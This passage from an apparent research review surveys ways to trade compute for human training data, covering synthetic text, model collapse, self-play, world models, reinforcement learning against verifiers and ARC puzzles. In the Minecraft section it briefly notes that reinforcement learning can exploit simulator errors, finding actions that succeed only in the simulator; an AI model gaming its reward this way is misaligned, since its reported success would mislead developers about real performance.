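These five factors overlap, so multiplying them to get a saving of nearly 25,000-fold, enough to close much of the gap between models and people, would count the same improvements several times. Repeated passes over the data contribute to both the Slowrun factor and Muennighoff and colleagues' factor, and both the Slowrun entry and the joint recipe get much of their gain from averaging several models.

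Random blanks and weight decay both prevent memorisation, so a model that already uses one gains less from the other. Switching from an ordinary model to diffusion lowered the loss by 0.28 when weight decay was weak, but adding blanks to a model with strong weight decay lowered it by at most about 0.03. To measure the combined effect of two methods, researchers have to train models with both.

The experiments are also small. The largest models trained from scratch on a few hundred million tokens or less had between 1 and 3 billion parameters, and the 960-pass Slowrun experiment used less than a thousandth of the compute of the dense K2-Horizon model. The results for unlimited compute are extrapolations from this range. They also apply to particular methods, and the best known method keeps changing. For example, one team estimated that 3.43 was the lowest loss a single model could reach on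 200 million tokens, then got below it with three small models.

The joint recipe is still far from a 100,000-fold saving in data. The Stanford team's curves approach a loss of about 1.9 as data grows without limit, and the recipe closes roughly a third of the gap between the standard result of 3.75 and that floor. If the curves hold far outside the range the team tested, a 100,000-fold saving would require closing about 93% of the gap, reaching a loss near 2.05 with the same 200 million tokens.

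## Training text made by models and programs

Repeated passes and ensembles get more out of a text without adding to it. A developer can also use compute to write new training text, called synthetic data. The data-processing inequality still applies, but the new text can help in two ways. It may pass on knowledge that the model writing it, the generator, learned from other human text, in which case the method uses far more human data than its token count includes. Or it may restate the original information in forms that are easier to learn from, in which case compute really does substitute for data.

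### Text written by a stronger model

Microsoft's Phi models made synthetic pretraining text well known. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) credits the series with pioneering the use of textbook-style synthetic text for production models. Phi-4's developers argued that such text particularly improves reasoning, but acknowledged that it can leave a model less grounded in facts and more likely to make them up. The Phi models don't show that a system can learn from little human text, because the models that wrote their synthetic text had already trained on a great deal of it.

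Rephrasing stays closer to a source because the generator receives a document and an instruction to rewrite it. One prompt in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) specifies easy English like that of textbooks and Wikipedia, and includes the line "Do not add or alter details."

Kang and colleagues compared rephrased and textbook-style text in more than 1,000 training runs at Meta. In the main experiments, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model either rewrote web pages or wrote new textbook chapters on topics from those pages. Models trained only on rephrased pages learned no faster than models trained on the raw pages. But a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds raw text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when the data budget was large. Models trained only on textbooks had a clearly higher loss than models trained on web pages. Mixtures may do better partly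 because each training set had few or no examples of some words that were common in the test text.

The comparison favours rephrasing because rewriting also cleans up the raw pages, which nobody had filtered for quality. By the usual operation counts, reading and rewriting the pages with the 7-billion-parameter generator would take about one and a half times as much compute as training a 1-billion-parameter model on the mixture. Making the training run 5 to 10 times shorter saves more compute than the rewriting uses. Generators with more than about 8 billion parameters did not produce better training text.

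### Teaching a model a few hundred books

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, used a stronger model to teach an already trained one the contents of 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens. They tested Meta's Llama 3 8B on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the texts, without giving it access to them. It scored 39.5% before any further training, and training it directly on the texts lowered its score.

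Direct training fails partly because a language model learns relations in the form in which it reads them. A model trained on sentences like "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A". The researchers' method, EntiGraph, therefore describes the same facts in many ways. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, first lists the people, places and ideas in a book. It then receives the book again with two or three items from the list and writes about how those items are related. Repeating this for many pairs and triplets turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million.

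After training on the 455 million tokens, Llama scored 56.2%. Training on paraphrases of the books improved the score much more slowly, and the team stopped after 38 million tokens. The original Llama scored 60.4% when a search system gave it passages from the books. Combining that system with the EntiGraph training raised the score to 62.6%.

GPT-4 Turbo generated all of the synthetic text, so EntiGraph depends on a stronger model. But GPT-4 scored 51.3% without the books, less than the much smaller model trained on the synthetic text, so at least some of the new knowledge must have come from the books.

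Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a simple mathematical model. In it, a book contains links between entities, and a language model memorises the links it reads but deduces nothing from them. EntiGraph follows chains of links and writes down the conclusions. If a book links A to B and B to C, the synthetic text can state how A relates to C. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 entities, each linked at random to two others on average. The corpus contains about 2,000 links, but by their formula, chains connect about 63% of all ordered pairs of entities, or about 630,000. The synthetic text can eventually cover all of those pairs, but not the rest, because nothing in the books implies a relation between them.

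### Rewriting a small pretraining corpus

EntiGraph begins with a model that has already read trillions of tokens. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, tested rewriting on models that start from random parameters and have a tenth or so of the text that Chinchilla's ratio recommends. Their method, SynPro, works in rounds:

1. A generator with 1 billion parameters rephrases each document and also recasts it in another format, such as a question and its answer.
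2. The new model trains on the original and generated text together until its loss on a separate reference set stops improving.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the generator, rewarding it for text that is well written, faithful to the source and useful to the model at its current stage. The generator then writes another version of the corpus, which joins the existing text.

To estimate how useful a generated passage is, the researchers briefly train a copy of the model on the reference set and measure how much its loss on the passage falls. A large fall suggests that the model can learn something from the passage that it also needs for the reference set.

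Three rounds were enough. The table shows how much fresh text, read once, would give the same average score on nine tests.

| Model | Human text available | Worth with repetition | Worth with SynPro | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M | 0.4 billion tokens | 2.9 billion | 9.9 billion | 3.4 |
| 400M | 0.8 billion | 6.6 billion | 34.1 billion | 5.2 |
| 400M | 1.2 billion | 7.9 billion | 67.6 billion | 8.6 |
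| 1.1B | 2.2 billion | 15.5 billion | 57.4 billion | 3.7 |
| 2B | 4 billion | 21.8 billion | 73.9 billion | 3.4 |

The ratios probably overstate the gain. Small models soon gain little from more fresh text, so a slight difference in score can correspond to many tokens. Going from 48 billion to 61 billion fresh tokens raised the 400-million-parameter model's average by about a tenth of a percentage point. SynPro may also have an advantage on the nine tests because they all consist of questions, and it turns much of its source text into questions and answers. On ordinary web text, SynPro lowered the 1.1-billion-parameter model's loss from 2.855 to 2.771. If the corrected Chinchilla constants hold for this text, training on roughly twice as much data would lower the loss by the same amount, which is well below the 3.7-fold saving that the test scores suggest.

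The generator had also trained on far more text than the new models were allowed. To test how much this mattered, Yu and Xiong built another generator from a 400-million-parameter model trained on only the 0.8 billion tokens. They used FLAN, a public collection of language tasks, to teach it to follow instructions, then applied the same reinforcement learning. The ratio fell only from 5.2 to 4.8, so most of the gain did not depend on the original generator's extra training text. The rewards still relied on outside help, because other pretrained models assessed whether the generated text was well written and faithful. Reinforcement learning raised the original generator's ratio from 2.1 to 5.2 and the share of its reformatted passages that were faithful to their sources from 35% to 96%.

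### Learning from related documents

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, avoid using a stronger model as a teacher. Their method relies on connections between documents. Ordinary pretraining treats each document as unrelated to the others, although a research paper and the computer code that implements it clearly have a lot in common. The method has three steps:

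1. A program converts every document into a list of numbers, so that similar documents get similar lists, and collects pairs that are close enough.
2. A model already pretrained on the same corpus learns to write the second document of a pair when given the first. Many documents have several partners, which teaches the model to produce varied text.
3. The model receives documents drawn at random from the corpus and writes a related one for each. A new model then trains on the real and generated documents together.

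The researchers suggest that the second step forces the model to work out the idea behind a document. If d₁ and d₂ are two documents about the same concept c, then

P(d₂ | d₁) = Σ P(d₂ | c) × P(c | d₁)

where the sum runs over all possible concepts. To predict the second document well, the model has to infer the concept from the first, which ordinary pretraining never requires. In one example, the model turned a forum post about coffeehouses in San Diego into an essay on espresso machines and beans.

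The experiments compared this method with repeating the same human text and with training on much more unique text, using the same number of training tokens in all three cases. A later version of the paper, *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, added a model with 6 billion parameters and claims that the method gives up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much unique data would bring.

| Model and training length | Human text | Generated text | Share of the gain in test accuracy | Share of the gain in perplexity on web text |
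|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, 200 billion tokens | 10 billion | 75 billion | 42% | 52% |
| 3B, 1 trillion tokens | 50 billion | 125 billion | 48% | 17% |
| 6B, 1 trillion tokens | 50 billion | 250 billion | 58% | 29% |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The last column comes from dividing the published gains, and it gives a less favourable picture of the two longer runs. Their accuracy figures are also noisy because the gains were small. The 6-billion-parameter model improved by 1.32 percentage points with synthetic text and 2.26 with more unique text, and on some tests the synthetic text did better than the real text it was meant to approximate. The "20 times" is generous as well. The team had only 482 billion unique tokens, so its longest comparison runs used less than 10 times as much unique text and repeated it. (In a smaller test, reading unique text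 twice was about as good as reading twice as much text once.)

The runs with repeated text used the same training settings as the others, so the comparison doesn't show how much they would have gained from stronger regularisation. The matched token counts also leave out the compute used to generate the synthetic text, which is 4% to 13% of the compute used to train the final model, by the usual operation counts. If the model that generates the text gets the full training budget, pretraining it takes as much compute as training the final model, so the whole procedure needs more than twice the compute of training the final model alone.

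### Data from programs

A program can also generate training data without any human text. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) start with a grid of 12 by 12 cells, each holding one of ten symbols at random. A tiny neural network with random parameters then repeatedly updates every cell based on its neighbourhood. They turn each two-by-two block of cells into a token and join the successive grids into a sequence. They discard sequences that a standard file-compression program can shrink by half or more, since those are too repetitive for a model to learn much from.

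Every sequence has its own update rule, so a model must work out the rule from the earlier grids to predict the next one. Lee and colleagues think this teaches a general skill of finding patterns in context, which also helps with language. They call the stage "pre-pre-training" because it comes before ordinary pretraining. After this stage, they keep most of the model's parameters but replace the layers that convert between tokens and the model's internal numbers, since automaton tokens have no meaning in English.

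Training on 164 million automaton tokens lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's perplexity on web text by nearly 6%. It also let models reach a given perplexity with up to 1.6 times fewer tokens. In one comparison, the 164 million automaton tokens prepared a model better than 1.6 billion tokens of web text did. The share of school mathematics problems that a 1.6-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%, but its results on a varied set of reasoning tasks improved by up to ten percentage points.

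Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, found that much of this gain depends on the model's starting values. They reproduced one of the experiments with a 400-million-parameter model, and automaton training improved perplexity by 5.4%. They then reduced the scale of the random values that initially represent each token from 1 to 0.02. With this change, the model trained without automata improved by 9%, and automaton training no longer gave any measurable advantage.

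They also gave every method the same total compute and tested whether spending part of it on automata helped. In some settings, they also tested strings of nested brackets, made-up programs that define and look up values, and real code. None of these beat spending all the compute on ordinary text, whether text was plentiful, limited to 100 million tokens, or far more abundant than Chinchilla's ratio recommends for the model's size. A few scores on tests of grammar and general ability improved, mostly at the smallest compute budget, but preliminary training on more web text raised the general-ability score about as much.

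The limited-text experiment is a weak test of what unlimited compute could do. Its budget of 10¹⁸ FLOP allowed models with 561 million to 708 million parameters only two or three passes over 100 million tokens. The first few passes are almost as good as fresh text, so the experiment compared automata with repetition when repetition is most useful. When Stern and colleagues added automaton or bracket training without taking compute away from the text, it helped models that had 50 or 100 million tokens of text. With a billion tokens, the advantage disappeared under the best starting values. This leaves open whether programs could help a learner with very little text after repetition has stopped working.

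Models also lost their ability to predict the synthetic sequences as soon as training switched to English. Mixing the sequences into every batch prevented this, but did not significantly improve the models' predictions of ordinary text.

### Model collapse and how to prevent it

Yu and Xiong cite work on model collapse by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues from 2024, which found that when models train repeatedly on generated text, rare material disappears first. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a surname appears once in a corpus of n tokens, and a model reproduces every word at exactly its original frequency. When it writes a new corpus of the same length, the surname will appear once on average, but the chance that it won't appear at all is

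(1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 37%

The next model can't learn a surname that is missing from the new corpus if it trains only on that corpus. After ten generations of this, about 84% of the surnames that originally appeared once will be gone. The count of a word that appeared a thousand times will hardly change in the first generation, since random variation shifts it by only about 3%.

Real generators often make this worse by favouring likely words. Yu and Xiong used a common setting that excludes the least likely choices for each token, which together make up at most a tenth of the total probability. They also found that, before they trained their generator to stay faithful, its text was more predictable than text written by people. A smaller difference remained after this training.

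The usual reply is that developers can keep the original text and add generated text to it. The surname then never disappears. Random errors also stop building up, because each new batch is a smaller share of the whole. The first generated batch makes up half of the corpus, the next a third and the one after that a quarter. A batch's contribution to the variance of a word's frequency depends on the square of its share, so the total is at most

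1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 0.64

times the variance from a single batch. If each corpus replaces the last, every generation adds roughly a full batch's worth.

This argument applies only to random errors. A generator that repeatedly makes the same false claim will add it to every batch, and keeping the original text does not remove it. In the synthetic bootstrapped pretraining experiments, automated checks found factual errors in 15.1% of documents generated from 10 billion tokens of human text, compared with 1.8% of real documents.

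### How much generated text to use

Kang and colleagues trained each model on generated text for only one generation, so their results provide little evidence about repeated rounds. They found no sign of collapse with rephrased text, but mixtures containing generated textbooks showed some of the patterns predicted by theories of model collapse. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook raw web pages after about 20 billion tokens, while one with two thirds did worse than the web pages. For rephrased text, the best share settled at around 30%. Using two thirds was slightly better with more data and slightly worse with larger models.

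Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining gave a different result for larger models. At a trillion training tokens, generated text made up 12.5% of the mixture for the 3-billion-parameter model and 25% for the larger one. The difference may be because the larger model also wrote its own text, with fewer factual errors, whereas Kang and colleagues used the same 7-billion-parameter generator for every model size.

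Keeping the text generated in earlier rounds also helps. When Yu and Xiong replaced that text each round instead of adding to it, their method's advantage over repetition fell from 5.2-fold to 2.8-fold.

### What the savings cost

| Method | What wrote the text | Reported gain | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third rephrased web pages | Outside 7B model | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster than with raw pages | About 1.5 times the cost of training a 1B model on the mixture |
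| SynPro | Outside 1B model | Worth 3.4 to 8.6 times as much text as repetition | Total GPU time 6 times that of repetition for the 400M model, 1.8 times for the 1.1B |
| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining | Model of the same size, trained on the same text | About half the accuracy gain from 10 to 20 times as much unique text | More than the cost of training the final model |
| Neural cellular automata | Small random networks | Up to 1.6 times fewer tokens, or no gain with better starting values | A few percent at most |

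The GPU times for SynPro cover each method up to the point where it stopped improving, so they include both SynPro's longer training and the time spent generating text. In these figures, rewriting takes a smaller share of the GPU time as the new model grows and the generator stays the same size.

None of these gains comes close to the 100,000-fold difference between models and people. A stronger generator would probably help more, but the human text used to train it would then have to be counted too. The methods that rely least on outside knowledge also started with more text than a person encounters. SynPro's self-trained generator had 800 million tokens, and the smallest corpus for synthetic bootstrapped pretraining had 10 billion.

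Rewriting may well work worse with less text, because a model has to learn the language before it can write useful versions of what it has read. The factual error rate in synthetic bootstrapped pretraining fell from 15.1% to 8.7% when the 3-billion-parameter generator had a longer training run and 50 billion tokens of human text instead of 10 billion. SynPro's advantage over repetition also grew with the amount of source text, from 3.4-fold at 0.4 billion tokens to 8.6-fold at 1.2 billion, though small models' insensitivity to extra data inflates the higher figure. The Stanford team's distilled ensembles showed that self-written text can help even at 200 million tokens, but the gain was a modest reduction in loss.

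## Self-play and learned simulators

DeepMind's game programs are the clearest case of compute replacing human data. They went from random moves to superhuman play without any human examples. When a program plays Go against itself, the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, whereas a model that rewrites its own training text has no reliable way to detect false statements in what it writes.

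### The AlphaGo Zero loop

In Go, two players place stones on a board of 19 by 19 points and try to surround more of it than their opponent. DeepMind's earlier AlphaGo programs began by imitating expert moves, and one of them beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, dropped the human games. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, has one neural network with two outputs. For any position, it gives a probability for each possible move and a value, which estimates how likely the current player is to win. Both are meaningless at first because the parameters are random. The program then repeats three steps:

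1. It searches. From the current position, it follows 1,600 lines of play, one after another. At each point it picks the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the average value of the positions that the move has led to so far, and the other is a bonus for moves that the network rates as likely but the search has seldom tried. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the search updates its averages.
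2. It plays. The program favours the moves that the search chose most often. Both sides use the same network, and the rules decide the winner.
3. It learns. Training moves the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its value closer to the actual result.

For each position, the third step minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is 1 if the current player went on to win and −1 otherwise, and v is the network's value. For each move, p is the network's probability and π is the search's probability. The last term discourages large parameters θ, much as weight decay does.

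Suppose the network gives a strong move a probability of 5%, but the search picks it in 640 of its 1,600 lines, or 40%, because it leads to good positions. Training moves the network's probability towards 40%. The next search starts from a better guess, so it wastes fewer lines on bad moves and produces better games to learn from. The results of finished games stop this from becoming circular. If the network overrates a type of position, players who reach it will lose more often than the network predicts, and training will lower the value the network gives it.

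In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

| Program | Games of self-play | Training time | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 3 days | Beat the version that defeated Lee Sedol 100–0 |
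| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | Beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion computer programs, and AlphaGo Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

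Training on human games produced weaker players than this loop did. DeepMind also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design to predict expert moves. It predicted them better than the self-taught network did, but within a day of training the self-taught player was beating it. DeepMind (2017) attributed AlphaGo Zero's strength to not being limited by human knowledge. AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but started from human games, also lost to AlphaGo Zero, though that comparison is less clean because Master also used some hand-designed features.

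Experience was still plentiful. A person who played five games a day would need about 2,700 years to play 4.9 million. If those games lasted around 200 moves each, the three-day run also evaluated something like 1.6 trillion imagined positions. Even the finished network depended on search. Without it, the larger AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 when it could look ahead. (A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about three games in four.)

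### What the games supplied

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge someone would have to replace to apply AlphaGo Zero to another game. The most important item is a perfect copy of the rules, which determine good play and let the search work out what each move leads to.

Simulation also has to be fast. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network, and it finished about 1,360 games of chess a second. A robot learning to fold laundry with physical clothes can only practise in real time.

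The result also has to be clear, which even Go's usual scoring rules don't guarantee. Players normally stop once they agree on who owns each area, and those rules don't work if a game ends before the borders are settled. DeepMind therefore trained the program under a stricter scoring system that gives every final position a winner.

Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength at every stage of training. A beginner who only played a champion would lose every game and learn little about which moves were better. A program playing a copy of itself wins about half the time, however good it becomes. Problems in mathematics or programming have no opponent, so something else has to adjust their difficulty.

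### Learning the rules from two hours of play

A program that isn't given the rules can try to learn them. A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what will follow from an action. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used one to play 26 Atari video games with only 100,000 decisions of practice in each, or about two hours of play.

The program compresses the screen into a list of numbers that represents the state of the game. Its world model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward. The program searches through these predicted states much as AlphaGo Zero searches through real positions. As the world model improves, the program also searches again from old situations, so the same two hours of play keep producing new training targets.

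Scores on this test are scaled so that random play is 0 and a human player is 1. EfficientZero V2 reached a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program that also learned its own simulator, reached a mean of 0.56 with the same amount of play. One important difference is that the EfficientZero programs check each predicted state against the state that followed, so the model learns from every step of play, even when there is no reward.

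The mean conceals large differences between games. The program beat the human score in 15 of them and fell short in 11.

| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 |
| Ms Pacman | 307 | 6,952 | 2,251 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. A program that never gets across during its two hours of play has no example of a reward to learn from. Even if its world model predicts the traffic perfectly, it will predict no reward in any future it simulates, and more searching won't change that. Compute can help a program learn more from an experience, but only once it has had that experience. The failure isn't inevitable, since several other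 programs scored more than 20 at Freeway with the same amount of play. But no program in the comparison did well at Private Eye, where rewards are also rare.

More compute did help in a separate set of simulated robot tasks, where increasing the number of imagined states per decision from 8 to 32 improved results on the harder tasks. The program's advantage over other programs shrank when all of them had more data, as one would expect if it was using compute to make up for having little data.

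### Minecraft from recordings

*EfficientZero V2* still allowed the program to play the game while learning. Dreamer 4, the program in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), learned the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing it, and did not play the game itself until its final test. The goal was to find a diamond, which requires steps such as gathering wood and making a series of better tools. This takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

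A model with 2 billion parameters first learned to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and the player's actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict when they had completed a task, such as making a pickaxe. Finally, it practised in gameplay it predicted itself, with reinforcement learning favouring actions that led to predicted success.

Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of 1,000 hour-long test games and an iron pickaxe in 29%. It found a diamond in only 0.7%, which is far from reliable, but no earlier system had found one after learning from recordings alone. VPT, an earlier OpenAI program that learned from 270,000 hours of video, rarely got beyond making sticks. Practice inside the world model improved Dreamer 4's results most for the hardest items.

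The recordings contained a lot of human knowledge. They showed people making each tool, and the data set marked when they succeeded. During the test, the researchers also gave the program a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks leading to the diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that Dreamer 4's predecessor found diamonds with no human data, but needed up to 100 million steps of live play, which is nearly 1,400 hours at Minecraft's usual 20 steps a second. In those experiments, larger models performed better and needed less data.

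Another experiment by Hafner and colleagues is more encouraging for learning from little data. They gave the model all 2,541 hours of video but included the players' actions for only 100 of them. The model got 85% of the benefit of having every action by one measure of image accuracy, and 100% by another. It could also predict the effects of actions in two regions of the game where it had seen video but no actions, and there it got about 80% of the benefit. A learner that has watched a lot of video may therefore need few examples of what its own actions do, although the video is also training data.

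A person completed 14 of 16 tasks attempted inside the simulator, compared with 5 in the best earlier simulator. But it retains only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. Reinforcement learning can exploit such errors by finding actions that succeed only in the simulator, so extra practice helps only to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

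### Whether imagined games count as experience

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, objects to describing such programs as learning from little experience. If AlphaZero turned out to need only 100 real games to learn the rules of chess and could simulate the other 40 million, he would find that interesting, but would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. He accepts that simulated practice is useful to an engineer with plenty of compute and little data, but denies that it makes a program as efficient as a person, who doesn't seem to play millions of games in the imagination.

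One reply is that people can't observe most of what their brains do. The brain replays recent experiences during sleep and rest, and solutions sometimes come to mind after a person has stopped thinking about a problem. Byrnes doubts that this amounts to as much practice as AlphaZero had. He also points out that a person lost in thought takes in less from the world, so rehearsal partly replaces new experience.

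His objection matters for comparisons with people, but it doesn't count against replacing data with compute. An imagined game is an example of that replacement, because it requires arithmetic and no new observation.

### Reinforcement learning against a verifier

Language models have no game score to learn from, but in mathematics and programming a verifier can check their answers. In a simple version of the standard method, the model attempts each problem several times, and the verifier scores each attempt 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program subtracts the problem's average score from each attempt's score. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successes get +0.75 and the failures −0.25. The program then adjusts the model to make every token in a successful attempt more likely and every token in a failed one less likely.

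This method gives much less precise feedback than AlphaGo Zero's search, which provides a separate target for every move. A correct solution may contain a mistake that the model later corrected, and training rewards the mistake too. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has less than a 1% chance of solving it in eight attempts, which is why the method needs a pretrained model.

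Researchers disagree about how much the method adds to the pretrained model. In 2025 a team led by Yang Yue at Tsinghua University compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts, the original models solved as many problems or more. Training seemed mainly to make the models choose good solutions they could already produce. Researchers at Nvidia later trained a model for longer on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt.

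### Models that set their own problems

A verifier can check answers, but training also requires problems. In *Absolute Zero*, the model writes the problems itself, and a computer checks them by running the model's programs. In one kind of problem, the model has to reconstruct a hidden program from examples of what the program does. The computer rejects programs that are unsafe or give different results each time.

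The system rewards the model for posing problems that it solves occasionally, and gives no reward for those it always or never solves. This keeps the problems at a useful level of difficulty, much as an equally strong opponent keeps games of Go challenging but winnable.

The system raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on programming and mathematics tests by about 10 points. A 3-billion-parameter model gained about 6 points, and a 14-billion-parameter model gained about 13. Stronger models gained more, as one would expect if the method draws on abilities from pretraining. The improvement in mathematics also suggests this, since the system never practised on mathematics problems.

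R-Zero, a 2025 system from researchers at Tencent and several universities, trains without a program to check the answers. One copy of a model writes mathematics problems, another tries to solve each one several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's scores by about 6.5 points in mathematics and 7.5 in general reasoning. But as the problems became harder over three rounds, the share of majority answers that were right fell from 79% to 63%, so training increasingly rewarded mistakes. Li and colleagues' argument about closed loops predicts this decline, because voting adds no information from outside the model.

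Researchers at Meta responded with SPICE, also in 2025, which adds outside text to self-play. The model reads a document and writes a question about it, then answers the question without seeing the document. The document provides a correct answer that doesn't depend on the model's opinion, and a large collection of documents keeps the questions varied. SPICE improved several models by an average of about 9 points in mathematics and 10 in general reasoning. A version without documents improved them less. The team argues that self-play without outside text stalls because models repeat their own errors and have access to both the question and the answer.

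Whether self-play needs outside text depends on what it is meant to teach. A system can keep discovering structure by running code, as it can by playing Go, but neither will teach it facts such as the terms of a treaty. SPICE gets such facts from human documents, so its progress in subjects that depend on them is evidence that human data still matters.

### How little a pass or fail reveals

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much a model could learn from these rewards. In pretraining, a model can learn from every token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a well-trained model can predict much of the text, so each token gives it only about 3 bits of information.

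A pass or fail result provides at most one bit, and the model may generate more than 10,000 tokens before it gets that result. That is less than 0.0001 bits per token, or about 30,000 times less than pretraining provides. On tasks that take a million tokens, the ratio is in the millions. A result provides a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. A model that succeeds 1% of the time gets an average of 0.08 bits per attempt.

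Ord acknowledges several weaknesses in the comparison. His figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less in either case. A developer can score partial success, which gives more than one bit. The bits may also differ greatly in value, because knowing whether a solution worked is nearly always useful, while the exact wording of a careless online comment usually isn't. The Chinchilla formula gives an idea of how much this matters. With its original constants, even a perfect predictor would have about 87% of Chinchilla's loss, so only around 0.4 of the 3 bits per token reflect anything the model could still learn. That would reduce Ord's ratio from 30,000 to about 4,000.

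A more fundamental objection is that Ord's calculation only limits how much a model can learn from the reward, and a model can also learn by computing, as AlphaZero did. A win, draw or loss carries at most 1.6 bits, so AlphaZero's 44 million chess games supplied less than 9 megabytes. If each of the 5,000 chips ran one search at a time, the program evaluated more than 3 trillion positions to play those games. It therefore got about one bit for every 46,000 evaluations, which is even less than in Ord's first example. It still became superhuman, because its search used the rules and those few bits to compute detailed training targets for every position.

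Ord accepts that reinforcement learning can produce extraordinary skill in a narrow field, such as that of DeepMind's game programs, but he is concerned about breadth. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, and he notes that its program for Go couldn't have beaten a child at noughts and crosses. Pretraining, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that nobody specifically chose, so he expects models that depend more on reinforcement learning to improve mainly at the tasks developers select. In *Absolute Zero*, training on code also improved performance in mathematics, which is some evidence against this view, but both are formal subjects and the model had already been trained on both.

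### The case for experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton make the optimistic case in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that imitating human data is approaching its limits in fields such as mathematics and science, and that future systems will learn mostly from acting in the world over long periods. The rewards would come from measurements, such as a person's heart rate and sleep for a health assistant, or exam results for a tutor.

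The main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a language that a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 proofs by people and generated another 100 million through reinforcement learning, in a field where proofs can be verified exactly and simulation takes little compute.

A tutor might wait a year for an exam result, and couldn't repeat the year with a different lesson plan. If a system could learn only from that final result, training it would be hopeless by Ord's arithmetic. Silver and Sutton expect systems to learn from everything they observe along the way and to plan with world models, as the Dreamer programs do. This would provide far more information than the reward alone, but it requires simulators that can predict how students and patients will behave, and Dreamer 4 still has trouble predicting even the contents of a Minecraft inventory.

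Even if Silver and Sutton are right, such systems would not be learning from very little data. Their proposal would free AI from its dependence on human text by having it learn from experience, which they expect to exceed the human record in both quantity and quality.

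## Learning a new task from a few examples, with and without pretraining

AlphaZero could practise one game millions of times, but many tasks come with only a handful of examples. How well a system learns from so few depends heavily on what it has already learned. The ARC puzzles are a good way to measure this, because researchers have tested both networks trained only on the puzzles and models pretrained on enormous amounts of text.

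François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle usually shows two to four pairs of coloured grids, and each grid has at most 30 by 30 cells. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. For example, the rule might move every object one cell to the right, or extend a line, turning whenever it hits a wall, until it meets another line. The solver then gets a new grid and has two attempts to apply the rule and get every cell right. The original collection, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 400 public training puzzles and 400 public evaluation puzzles.

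### Learning from one puzzle alone

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, built CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters. It starts from random values for each puzzle and trains only on that puzzle. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that it ran on a single consumer graphics card.

The idea is to find the shortest program that prints the whole puzzle, with the missing grid filled in any way the program likes. A program that stores every grid cell by cell is long. One that stores the rule once and applies it to each input is shorter, and it fills in the missing grid by the same rule. This is Solomonoff's preference for short programs again. Searching through all programs would take far too long, so CompressARC uses gradient training instead:

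1. It draws a set of random numbers, called noise.
2. The network turns the noise into a probability for each colour in every cell of every grid, including the missing one.
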